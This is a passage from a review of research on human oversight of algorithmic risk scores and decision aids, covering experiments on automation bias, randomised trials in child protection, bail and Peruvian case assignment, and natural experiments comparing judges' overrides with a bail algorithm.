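Officers trusted the advice more when it matched professional judgment. When the system gave no explanation, trust averaged about 5.3 for matching advice and 4.7 for conflicting advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all the scenarios, the estimated difference was 0.38 points. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 25% higher odds of following the recommendation, although this estimate is imprecise and the true increase could be close to zero.

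Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already thought. Their data support this more firmly for trust than for behaviour, because an officer who goes to the motorway when the system recommends it might have gone there anyway. A group that received no recommendation could have shown how often this happens, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. Trust in conflicting advice was also above the midpoint of the scale, so officers hardly dismissed it. The scenarios don't include where the suspects went, so the study can't show whether the officers were right to be wary.

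Experiments on risk scores by Ben Green and Yiling Chen suggest that selective adherence can also depend on race. They asked members of the American public to predict whether defendants would offend again, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk. If screeners behaved like this, a county could introduce an even-handed score and still treat families unequally. If two families both scored 19, for example, a screener might ask her supervisor to close one family's case but leave the default in place for the other.

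Other participants barely reacted to the algorithm. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had people predict reoffending, then showed them a program's prediction and let them revise their own. Agudo and colleagues report that participants changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Participants knew the program was right 68 per cent of the time, so their reluctance may have been partly reasonable. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that people changed their predictions little even when they were given feedback on the program's accuracy or paid for correct predictions.

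These experiments provide little evidence that people will do whatever an algorithm recommends. They provide more evidence that operators keep the advice they already agree with, which can make human review less reliable in two ways. An officer who shares a system's error has no reason to correct it, and one who is mistaken may reject the system's advice when it is right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

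If early advice anchors people's judgment, one remedy is to make them commit to an answer before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this in Spain with 150 people, who judged whether defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. Witness statements pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence, and a fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The system was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half of the participants gave their judgment before they saw the system's rating and half afterwards. Everyone also had to confirm or modify the rating.

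In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the answer that the witnesses supported, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. When the people who had judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

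Few participants adopted the system's error outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the wrong rating and 32 gave the right answer. The other 32 must have chosen the remaining option, a medium probability of guilt. Wrong advice mostly made people less sure of an answer that many had already got right. Counting how often operators agree with a system's errors would not capture this harm.

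A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen a wrong rating put the guilt of apparently innocent defendants at 28, compared with 18 among those who had not yet seen it. Once both groups had seen the rating, about 30 per cent of each got all three misleading cases right.

Earlier tests were more encouraging. Green and Chen found that people predicted pretrial risk most accurately when they made their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise theirs. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants had to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who had answered before seeing it did better and followed it less, although it still influenced them somewhat.

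An agency could still benefit from recording operators' first answers, even if they later abandon them. If a screener writes "close" and changes it to "investigate" after seeing the score, a colleague can see from the record that the score changed her mind and look at the case again. Agudo and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which the human decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person settles any disagreement.

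### Explanations

Selten and colleagues found that explaining recommendations made no significant difference to officers' trust in them, although many proposals for trustworthy AI assume that operators will judge advice better if they know the reasons for it. Some officers received a one-sentence reason with each recommendation, such as that robbers often flee by the motorway. When the advice conflicted with officers' judgment, average trust was 4.98 with an explanation and 4.73 without. When the advice matched their judgment, average trust was almost the same with or without an explanation. A larger study might detect a small effect, but that effect would probably be smaller than the effect of agreeing with the advice.

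More trust would have been an improvement only if it went to the correct recommendations. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on predictive policing with retired officers and members of the public, compared text, visual and combined explanations. The combined version raised the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions, and none of the versions helped people trust the system only as much as they should. Van der Waa and colleagues, whose work Selten and colleagues cite, found that explanations can even persuade people to follow incorrect recommendations.

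These experiments tested particular explanations, mostly short ones. An officer learns nothing new from a reason such as "robbers often flee by the motorway". An explanation might be more useful if it let the operator check the system's facts. For example, a screener who learned that a score was based partly on a jail record could notice that the record belonged to another woman.

### Accountability and the sense of having a choice

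Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to the flight task in 2000 to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the idea that people defer partly to save effort, since someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to check the instruments.

The kind of accountability matters, however. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an operator who expects blame only for errors made against the recommendation will follow it too often. The flight experiment held people accountable for accuracy, whether or not they agreed with the machine, whereas an agency that demands a written justification only for overrides holds operators accountable for disagreeing.

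AI assistance may also make people feel less accountable. *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation* (2026), published in *Government Information Quarterly*, reports an experiment in which 399 respondents read scenarios of frontline public work. AI assistance lowered respondents' sense of accountability, especially their expectation that they would have to account for their actions. Much of this drop seemed to come from respondents feeling that they had less discretion. The experiment also examined gender representation, the idea that officials act for citizens of their own gender, which unexpectedly made the drop worse.

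This result suggests one way that constraining operators could backfire. A screener who feels that the software has decided may feel less responsible for the outcome and so check less carefully. Each step has some experimental support, but from different experiments with different tasks, and none of the studies tested the whole sequence. Perceived discretion is also self-reported, so the evidence that it causes the fall in accountability is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself.

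Operators who lose discretion do not necessarily resist, either. The survey experiment in *Artificial intelligence, types of decisions, and street-level bureaucrats* (Wang, Xie and Li, 2024) also found that AI reduced perceived discretion, but it made respondents more willing to implement the decision. An agency could easily take this willingness as a sign that the system is working well, even if workers had only stopped feeling that the decision was theirs.

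### A right to adjust the output

Algorithm aversion became a prominent research topic after Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people are less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This gives an agency a reason to allow overrides apart from correcting errors, since operators might otherwise ignore the system or work around it.

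Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how much this remedy reduces accuracy. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. In one group the estimate automatically became the participant's answer, while in the other participants could change it as much as they liked.

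Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time even when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Those who could adjust it felt more confident in their answers, but the answers were slightly less accurate. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with adjustments and 17.4 without.

Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but they didn't correct the worst ones more often or by more. They adjusted 60 per cent of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 per cent of the better estimates. When they intervened, they moved the worst estimates by 9.6 percentiles on average and the better ones by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an emergency brake.

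That conclusion is a little harsh on the monitors. They saw only the nine facts that the model had used, so they couldn't tell when a pupil had done far better or worse than those facts suggested. They had no private information, in the previous section's terms, so their adjustments could do little but add noise. The experiment is good evidence against letting people adjust a system's output when they have no more information than the system. It is much weaker evidence about operators who do have more, such as a screener who has just heard about an aunt.

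The loss of accuracy was also small, at 0.6 of a percentile. An agency might willingly accept it if a right to adjust the model's output persuaded staff to use a model much better than their own judgment. In Zurich the right would have brought no such benefit, because the alternative to the model was an equally accurate person. The value of the right therefore depends on how reluctant operators are to use the system and how much better it is than what they would do without it.

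### When the combination beats the better of the two

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the chosen task. For a broader view, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. A *g* of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

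People working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was stronger. Combinations also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

The same researchers published a newer synthesis in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Almost none of the studies had been in the earlier analysis, but the pattern was the same.

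| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

If the law requires a human decision, the first row applies, and it suggests that operators should usually have the system's output. The second row applies to an agency that could make the system's decision binding. It suggests that when the system performs better than the operator, the operator's overrides would not, on average, improve on the system alone.

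Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit in fact-checking came from dividing up the cases. In the 2026 studies, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, which does not fit well with the policing experiments. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, so something other than the division of work or the explanation may have caused the improvement.

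The averages may not apply to a hotline. Results varied enormously between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone. Comparing the combination with the better of the person's and the AI's solo scores also biases the result slightly against the combination, because the better score is sometimes higher by luck. Most importantly, a test with an answer key usually gives the person and the AI the same material, so the person has no private information that could justify an override.

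### What a test case leaves out

Participants in these experiments have little to lose. In Zurich, a student could earn 15 Swiss francs for a prediction close to the truth. A screener risks blame when she closes a high-scoring report, but the nine in ten citizens who rejected the lowest score in the teacher experiment would not have had to explain themselves if the teacher they kept had turned out badly.

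Participants also have no time to form habits, because they see only three, nine or twenty cases, usually from a system they have never used before. Automation bias in aviation developed around equipment that people had learned to trust, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference in public agencies could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems. A screener who has seen the score match her own judgment two hundred times may not look closely at the next score.

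A heavy caseload could have a similar effect. Someone answering an online survey can spend as long as she likes on one teacher, whereas a hotline screener has other calls waiting. The test cases also present the score and the contrary evidence side by side, so participants only have to decide which to believe, while a real operator has to find the evidence herself. These experiments therefore test errors of commission much better than errors of omission. They can show whether a screener would ignore a report that a baby is losing weight, but not whether a low score would stop her from asking about the baby's weight.

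Participants in these experiments also decide alone. Selten and colleagues note that police officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly. Colleagues might spot an error that one officer would miss, or they might teach a newcomer that officers don't usually challenge the system's advice.

Agudo and colleagues based their experiments on an imaginary version of RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Most participants refused to endorse the imaginary system's errors, whereas officials who use the real one disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers wrote cases in which the system was plainly wrong, while officials may agree with most of the ratings they see. But officials also need a second person's approval to change a rating, which participants in the experiments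 did not.

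## Randomised trials in working agencies

In a field trial, operators handle real families' cases while other cases wait and colleagues may disagree with them. The agency shows them a tool's output in a random set of cases and hides it in the rest, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of access to the tool. Agencies usually have to arrange this on purpose, but a limit in one county's software produced something close to it by accident. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses that accident to study the effect of a score.

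Trials of risk scores compare operators who have no score with operators who see one but can ignore it. These trials measure the effect of access to the score, so they can't show what would happen if an agency made it binding. Suppose 100 children get the top score, and a team that can see the scores investigates 60 of them. A binding rule would send an investigator to the other 40 as well, and the trial has no record of how a visit would have affected them.

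### A risk score for teams in Colorado

The most detailed evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a study of one of Colorado's largest counties, where child protection workers decide in teams which reports to investigate. On weekday mornings, three or four teams of about five people review the reports that have come in since they last met. One member looks up records while another types notes, and the whole team has to agree on whether to send an investigator. The teams send one for about 30 per cent of reports.

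The county's tool is closely related to Allegheny's and uses the same 1-to-20 scale for the chance of removal within two years. A score of 15 corresponds to a 14 per cent chance and a score of 20 to 48 per cent. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, and it does not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it did use, so the score summarised old records, and workers still had to judge the new report themselves.

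From November 2020 to March 2022, the software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time somebody reported it, and kept it in that group if somebody reported it again. After hearing the allegation read out, the team could see the scores for households in one group, but the same screen showed no score for the other group. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

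Teams with the score investigated about as many children as teams without it, but children in the score group later had 21 per cent fewer injury-related hospital admissions, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. A gap at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100 if the score made no difference (p = 0.068). The evidence is slightly stronger for an index that combines six kinds of hospital contact, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children.

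Much of the gain seems to come from the worst cases. Without the score, 1.5 per cent of children were among the most harmed one per cent of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6 per cent with it, a difference of roughly 20 children. Grimon and Mills had planned neither this comparison nor the combined index in advance, although other ways of combining the outcomes gave results similar to the index's. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trial plans, already listed hospital claims for injuries. They added the detailed list of hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records.

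Earlier versions of the study reported larger falls in injury admissions. The fall was 32 per cent in an abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), a conference session programme, and 29 per cent in another version. Grimon and Mills have since excluded 544 children whose reports went to an overflow meeting where nobody used the tool. This removed an odd finding from an earlier draft, that teams with the score had become less likely to investigate high-scoring children. The study is still good evidence that the tool reduced injury admissions, but the changes between drafts make it weaker evidence of the size of the reduction.

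Grimon and Mills have ties to the tool's developers, though they did not build it themselves. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed it and supplied the scores and the random assignments. The study also belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who built the Allegheny model. However, the main outcomes come from the state hospital association's records, which the developers did not help produce.

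### What changed in the meetings

It is not obvious how a score can help if teams don't follow it. In this county, the chance of an investigation was nearly the same for high-scoring and low-scoring children, whether or not the team could see the score. One sensible reason is that state law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Another is that the county had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

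Teams with the score chose different children, though. The children they decided not to investigate had a later harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those whom teams without the score decided not to investigate. The county sent no investigator to either group, so the difference probably reflects better choices about whom to leave alone. Among the children who were investigated, investigators discovered an injury in about 11 per cent when teams had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they did not. The investigators did not receive the score, so it probably did not make them look harder.

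Grimon and Mills searched the teams' notes for an explanation. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The researchers think that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. For example, a team considering the nine-year-old who comes to school unwashed could see the family's past quickly and spend its few minutes on the lost flat. The benefits were concentrated in difficult reports, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

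This account is plausible, but the notes support it only modestly. The researchers chose the groups of words themselves, with the tool's likely effects in mind, and the result for siblings and custody could be due to chance (p = 0.059). When they trained a program to tell from a meeting's topics whether the team had seen a score, it did only slightly better than guessing. The score may also have mainly reminded teams to think about the past, whatever number it showed. Opening the tool can't by itself have caused the difference, because teams also opened it for the households without a score and wrote down that there was none.

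If the account is right, the workers distinguished the risk of harm from the benefit of acting, as McLaughlin and Spiess do. They used a forecast of risk to help judge whether a visit would do any good. A rule that sent investigators to the cases with the highest scores would have removed that judgment.

### Estimating rules that the county did not try

Grimon and Mills could not add a third group in which the software decided, because the law's requirements do not always match the scores. Instead, they estimated how such a rule might have performed. They ranked the children in the group without scores by predicted risk and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 per cent, the same share that the teams investigated.

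Where the rule and the team agreed, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. Where the team had investigated a child whom the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, an assumption that favours the rule. Nobody knows what a visit would have achieved for the children whom only the rule would have investigated, so the researchers tried a range of benefits. If the assumed benefit was 0.3 standard deviations, a harm index of 0.4 would become 0.1. No child's index could fall below the value for having no hospital contact of these kinds.

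Teams with the score did slightly better than this generous version of the rule, unless a visit reduced harm by more than a full standard deviation, which the researchers consider unrealistic. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, so the calculation doesn't prove that the teams were better than the software, but it does mean that the county had no good evidence for letting the software decide.

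A milder constraint would require teams to investigate every child above a high cut-off. This can help only if teams are passing over high-scoring children who then come to harm. Teams without the tool were doing so, and the children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was only about 0.1. They had apparently already found most of the children whom a mandate would have caught, and the mandate would have added many visits to other families.

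That estimate comes from only one of the twenty scores and is imprecise (p = 0.07 for the difference). High harm among the children passed over also doesn't prove that a visit would have prevented it. Still, the comparison suggests that a mandate could help most where operators cannot see the score or do not look at it.

The trial is much less informative about racial disparities, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in the lower half of predicted risk than other children in that half. With the score, the rates were similar. But some of the groups in this comparison may have contained as few as 23 children. Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by an estimated 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts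 reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a command in their statistical software.

The findings about which children the software alone would have picked for investigation are more reliable, because they require only a ranking of the children and no guess about the effect of a visit. The software alone would have picked significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it. Human review seems to have prevented that increase.

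### Trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. For a random set of referrals, supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. There were also fewer later reports that the children had been maltreated. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

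Fewer later reports could mean less maltreatment, but they could also result from the placements themselves, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report. More placements are not necessarily a benefit either, because although some rescue children, others needlessly separate them from their families. If a score was trained to predict placements, as in Allegheny, extra placements among high-scoring children will also make it look more accurate than it is. Independent records of injuries, like those in Colorado, would help to separate these possibilities.

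The trial in Douglas County, Colorado, came earlier. It began in February 2019 and lasted a year, according to the *Douglas County Decision Aid* page of the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the tool. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman studied whether access to the score changed decisions to investigate, how long decisions took, and later reports and foster placements. The Centre's methodology report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), calls the evaluation independent.

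According to Grimon and Mills, team discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what happened to families afterwards. COVID-19 disrupted the trial, and so did its method of randomisation complicate the results. Chance determined whether a team had the tool on a given day, so a family reported again got a new draw. If each draw had even odds, a family with three reports had a seven in eight chance that a team would see its score at least once. Long-term differences between the groups would then largely disappear, even if the tool worked. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the score helped children, but transcripts of the team meetings offer other evidence about how workers used it.

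### A bail score in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. The PSA uses criminal history and age to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA only if the number was even.

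The researchers analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases and found that the PSA had little overall effect on bail decisions or defendants' later behaviour. They found hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) later compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including in cases where the judge had not seen it. The percentages below are calculated from that paper's counts.

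| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge changed some decisions in response to the PSA, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the total. Most of the agreement in the second column would have happened anyway, since the judge matched the recommendation in seven out of ten cases without seeing it.

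To find out whether the decisions became more accurate, the researchers had to deal with selectively observed outcomes. Nobody can see how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation offers a way round this. Let *B* be the share of defendants who would commit a new crime if the judge released them on a signature bond. It is unknown, but apart from luck it is the same in both groups. Let *M* be the share whom the judge releases in this way and who do commit one, and let *C* be the share who get cash bail. The judge sets cash bail for *B* − *M* of the defendants who would have committed a crime, so the share who get it needlessly is

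*C* − (*B* − *M*) = *C* + *M* − *B*.

Subtracting one group from the other cancels out *B*. In Imai and colleagues' counts, *M* was 22.4 per cent without the PSA and 21.3 per cent with it, while *C* rose by 0.4 points. Needless cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points, and the two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a rise of about 0.8 points. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement in accuracy.

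In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so they calculated the best and worst results it could have had. When the PSA would have required cash bail and the judge released the person, the records show what happened. They don't show what would have happened in the opposite disagreements, where the judge required cash bail and the PSA would have released the person, but these made up less than a tenth of cases. The researchers report that the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes. It would have required cash bail for too many people whom the judge could safely release. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that test dates from 2024 or earlier and is weak evidence about current models.

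The accuracy measure counts a needless cash bail and a missed crime as equally bad unless the researchers weight them differently. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is considered much worse than an unnecessary restriction. A county that puts a very high value on preventing crime could therefore accept all the figures and still think the judge too lenient.

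Both papers use interim data, and Grimon and Mills point out that only one judge was involved. Another judge might have ignored the score or relied on it heavily. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) re-uses the Dane County data with simulated judges to examine how judges' biases can distort such estimates. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report to the county, but Ben-Michael and colleagues still used the interim data in 2025.

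The county planned to give judges the PSA in all eligible cases from January 2020, six months before Imai and colleagues' first draft, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The weak effect is not unusual for courts. In a review of the research, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) finds that such tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

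### Taking the decision away from managers in Peru

None of these trials took authority away from anyone, but Peru's environmental enforcement agency did in 2023. It had a backlog of cases against companies and was hiring dozens of temporary legal analysts to clear it. Managers normally decided which analyst got which case. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compares their choices with those of an algorithm the agency had built with a consultant. The algorithm assigned cases based on their complexity, legal deadlines and likely workload, and on each analyst's capacity.

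The final sample had 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Each analyst was randomly assigned to receive a list from either the algorithm or their manager. To keep the cases comparable, the agency had the algorithm draw up lists for everyone, then erased the lists for the managers' group and asked managers to distribute those cases themselves.

Analysts with lists from managers finished 44 per cent of their cases by the end of the year, compared with 38 per cent for analysts with lists from the algorithm. After adjustment for differences between cases and analysts, the gap was 5 percentage points. The evidence for this gap is moderate, because one as large appeared about 7 times in 100 when the researchers reshuffled the assignments at random. They found no clear difference in fines or appeals, so the managers' analysts do not seem to have saved time by doing worse work.

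Managers apparently did better because they knew their staff. When managers assigned cases, those given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to others. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points. The loss in timely completion came mostly from complex cases. The algorithm had no data on who wrote well, who was reliable under pressure or who knew the case law of a particular industry. It also ran in June, before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, so it assigned some cases without any information about who would handle them.

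The trial may overstate the managers' advantage. Because the algorithm handled the other analysts, the managers had fewer to think about than usual and could take more care over each one. Before sending out the cases, the agency also dropped seven of the 46 lists in the managers' group but only two of the 58 in the algorithm's. The remaining cases and analysts looked similar in the two groups, but the researchers could not check qualities that the agency had not recorded.

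A much less restrictive intervention was also tested, in which the list showed a suggested completion date for a random selection of cases and the analyst could ignore it. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, again with only moderate certainty. The gain appeared mainly on lists that managers had drawn up, although the difference between the two kinds of list could be due to chance. Analysts may have achieved some of the gain by doing the dated cases first and leaving the others until later.

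An agency that let managers amend the algorithm's lists might get a better result than either method alone, but nobody tested this in Peru. Limits on discretion can help where officials play favourites or take bribes. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite trials for and against such limits. Work on tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India suggests that performance can fall when officials lose the power to choose their targets. In a study by Bai and colleagues, however, workers thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a person did, and they became more productive.

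### Why the trials disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In Colorado, injury admissions fell by a fifth, but later reports to child protection fell by only about 5 per cent, which could be chance. Without the hospital records, the trial would have looked like a failure. Later reports from the police fell by 12.5 per cent and those from schools and other education staff rose by 7.6 per cent, though either change could also be chance. Reports depend on who is watching a family as well as on what happens to the child. The fall in reports in Northampton and the fall in injuries in Colorado are therefore different kinds of success, and neither confirms the other.

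The stage of the decision matters too. The law and the county's resources left a Colorado team deciding whether to investigate little room to send out more investigators, so the score could mostly help it choose different families. In Northampton, the effects appeared in services and foster placements, where a supervisor who acts on a high score can change a child's life directly. Mistakes at that stage are also harder to undo than an unnecessary first visit, after which the investigator can simply leave.

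Working in a group may have helped in Colorado. Five people who have to agree must give their reasons aloud, and any of them can object if a colleague dismisses a score or relies on it too much. The Dane County judge did not have to persuade any colleagues. Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced some disparities more in larger teams, but they could not detect a difference by team size in its effect on harm. The county did not assign workers to teams at random, so other differences between the teams may explain the result.

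How much information the tool and the human each lacked may explain more. Peru's algorithm lacked information that managers used every day, and that information went unused once the decision was taken away from them. The Colorado tool did not include the new allegation, but workers knew this from their training and still made the decision, so they could consider the allegation themselves. The tool also saved them a good deal of work by combining several hundred items from years of disorganised records. The Dane County judge already had the information behind the PSA, and could easily review it without help because it was only the person's age and a handful of facts about past offences.

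## Natural experiments on whether overrides were right

A field trial measures what happens when an agency shows operators a score. To decide whether operators should be free to override it, the agency also needs to know how often their overrides are right. Most of the evidence on this comes from natural experiments, in which an accident of administration sorts cases almost at random. For example, a court rota may send similar defendants to different judges, or a software fault may give some families the wrong score.

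### Outcomes that nobody can see

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the same people. The judge therefore releases ten people whom the algorithm would jail, and jails ten whom it would release. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 12 miss a court date or are arrested again, and ten of those 12 are among the 70 whom the algorithm would also have released. The algorithm's total would include those ten, plus anyone who would have missed court or been arrested again among the ten people whom only the judge jailed. How many would have is unknown because they were in jail, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 10, slightly better than the judge's 12, to 20, which is much worse.

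This is the problem of selectively observed outcomes, which the Dane County researchers used randomisation to get round. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve it. Researchers also can't safely assume that the jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the score leaves out.

Another way round the problem is to use courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. Every judge then faces a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's records show how the people whom a strict judge jails might have behaved. Ideally, one judge would release everybody with a low score, but few do, so researchers extrapolate. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants and 12 per cent of those released misbehave, while a colleague releases 90 per cent and 13 per cent misbehave.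 Extending a straight line through these two points suggests that an algorithm that released every low-scoring defendant would have a misconduct rate of about 14 per cent. Repeating this for other score cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate.

### Bail judges against their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, from October 2016 to March 2020. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of cases.

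Judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. Defendants who could not pay their bail are counted as detained.

The outcomes of lenient overrides can be observed because the defendants were released. The published figures, when combined, suggest that about 29 per cent of people released against the algorithm's advice missed court or were arrested again, compared with about 14 per cent of those released in line with it. In hindsight, the recommendation to detain was wrong in about 71 per cent of these overrides, which is the share *q* in the break-even condition. That is enough to justify the overrides if misconduct is no worse than a needless detention, but not if misconduct is four times as bad,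 because *q* would then have to exceed 80 per cent. The figure doesn't show that the judges chose well, because most defendants with the highest risk scores might have behaved well whichever of them the judges released.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate to separate skill from leniency. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated the misconduct rate among the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores. On this test, a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only if she ranks defendants differently, not because she is more lenient.

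About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10 per cent did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Without the rota, the estimated share of judges who did worse would range from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether one made the best or worst possible assumptions about the detained defendants.

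The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this finding is less secure. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent misbehaved, while the extrapolated rate for all defendants is 14.7 per cent. Because judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the people they jailed would have misbehaved, and that on balance they jailed the safer people. But an error of one percentage point in the extrapolated rate would change the 9 per cent by about six points. The 69 per cent also has a wide margin of error, and the true share could be close to 40 per cent.

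The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, for everyone beyond that point, made the assumption most favourable to the judges. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed about 95 per cent of them.

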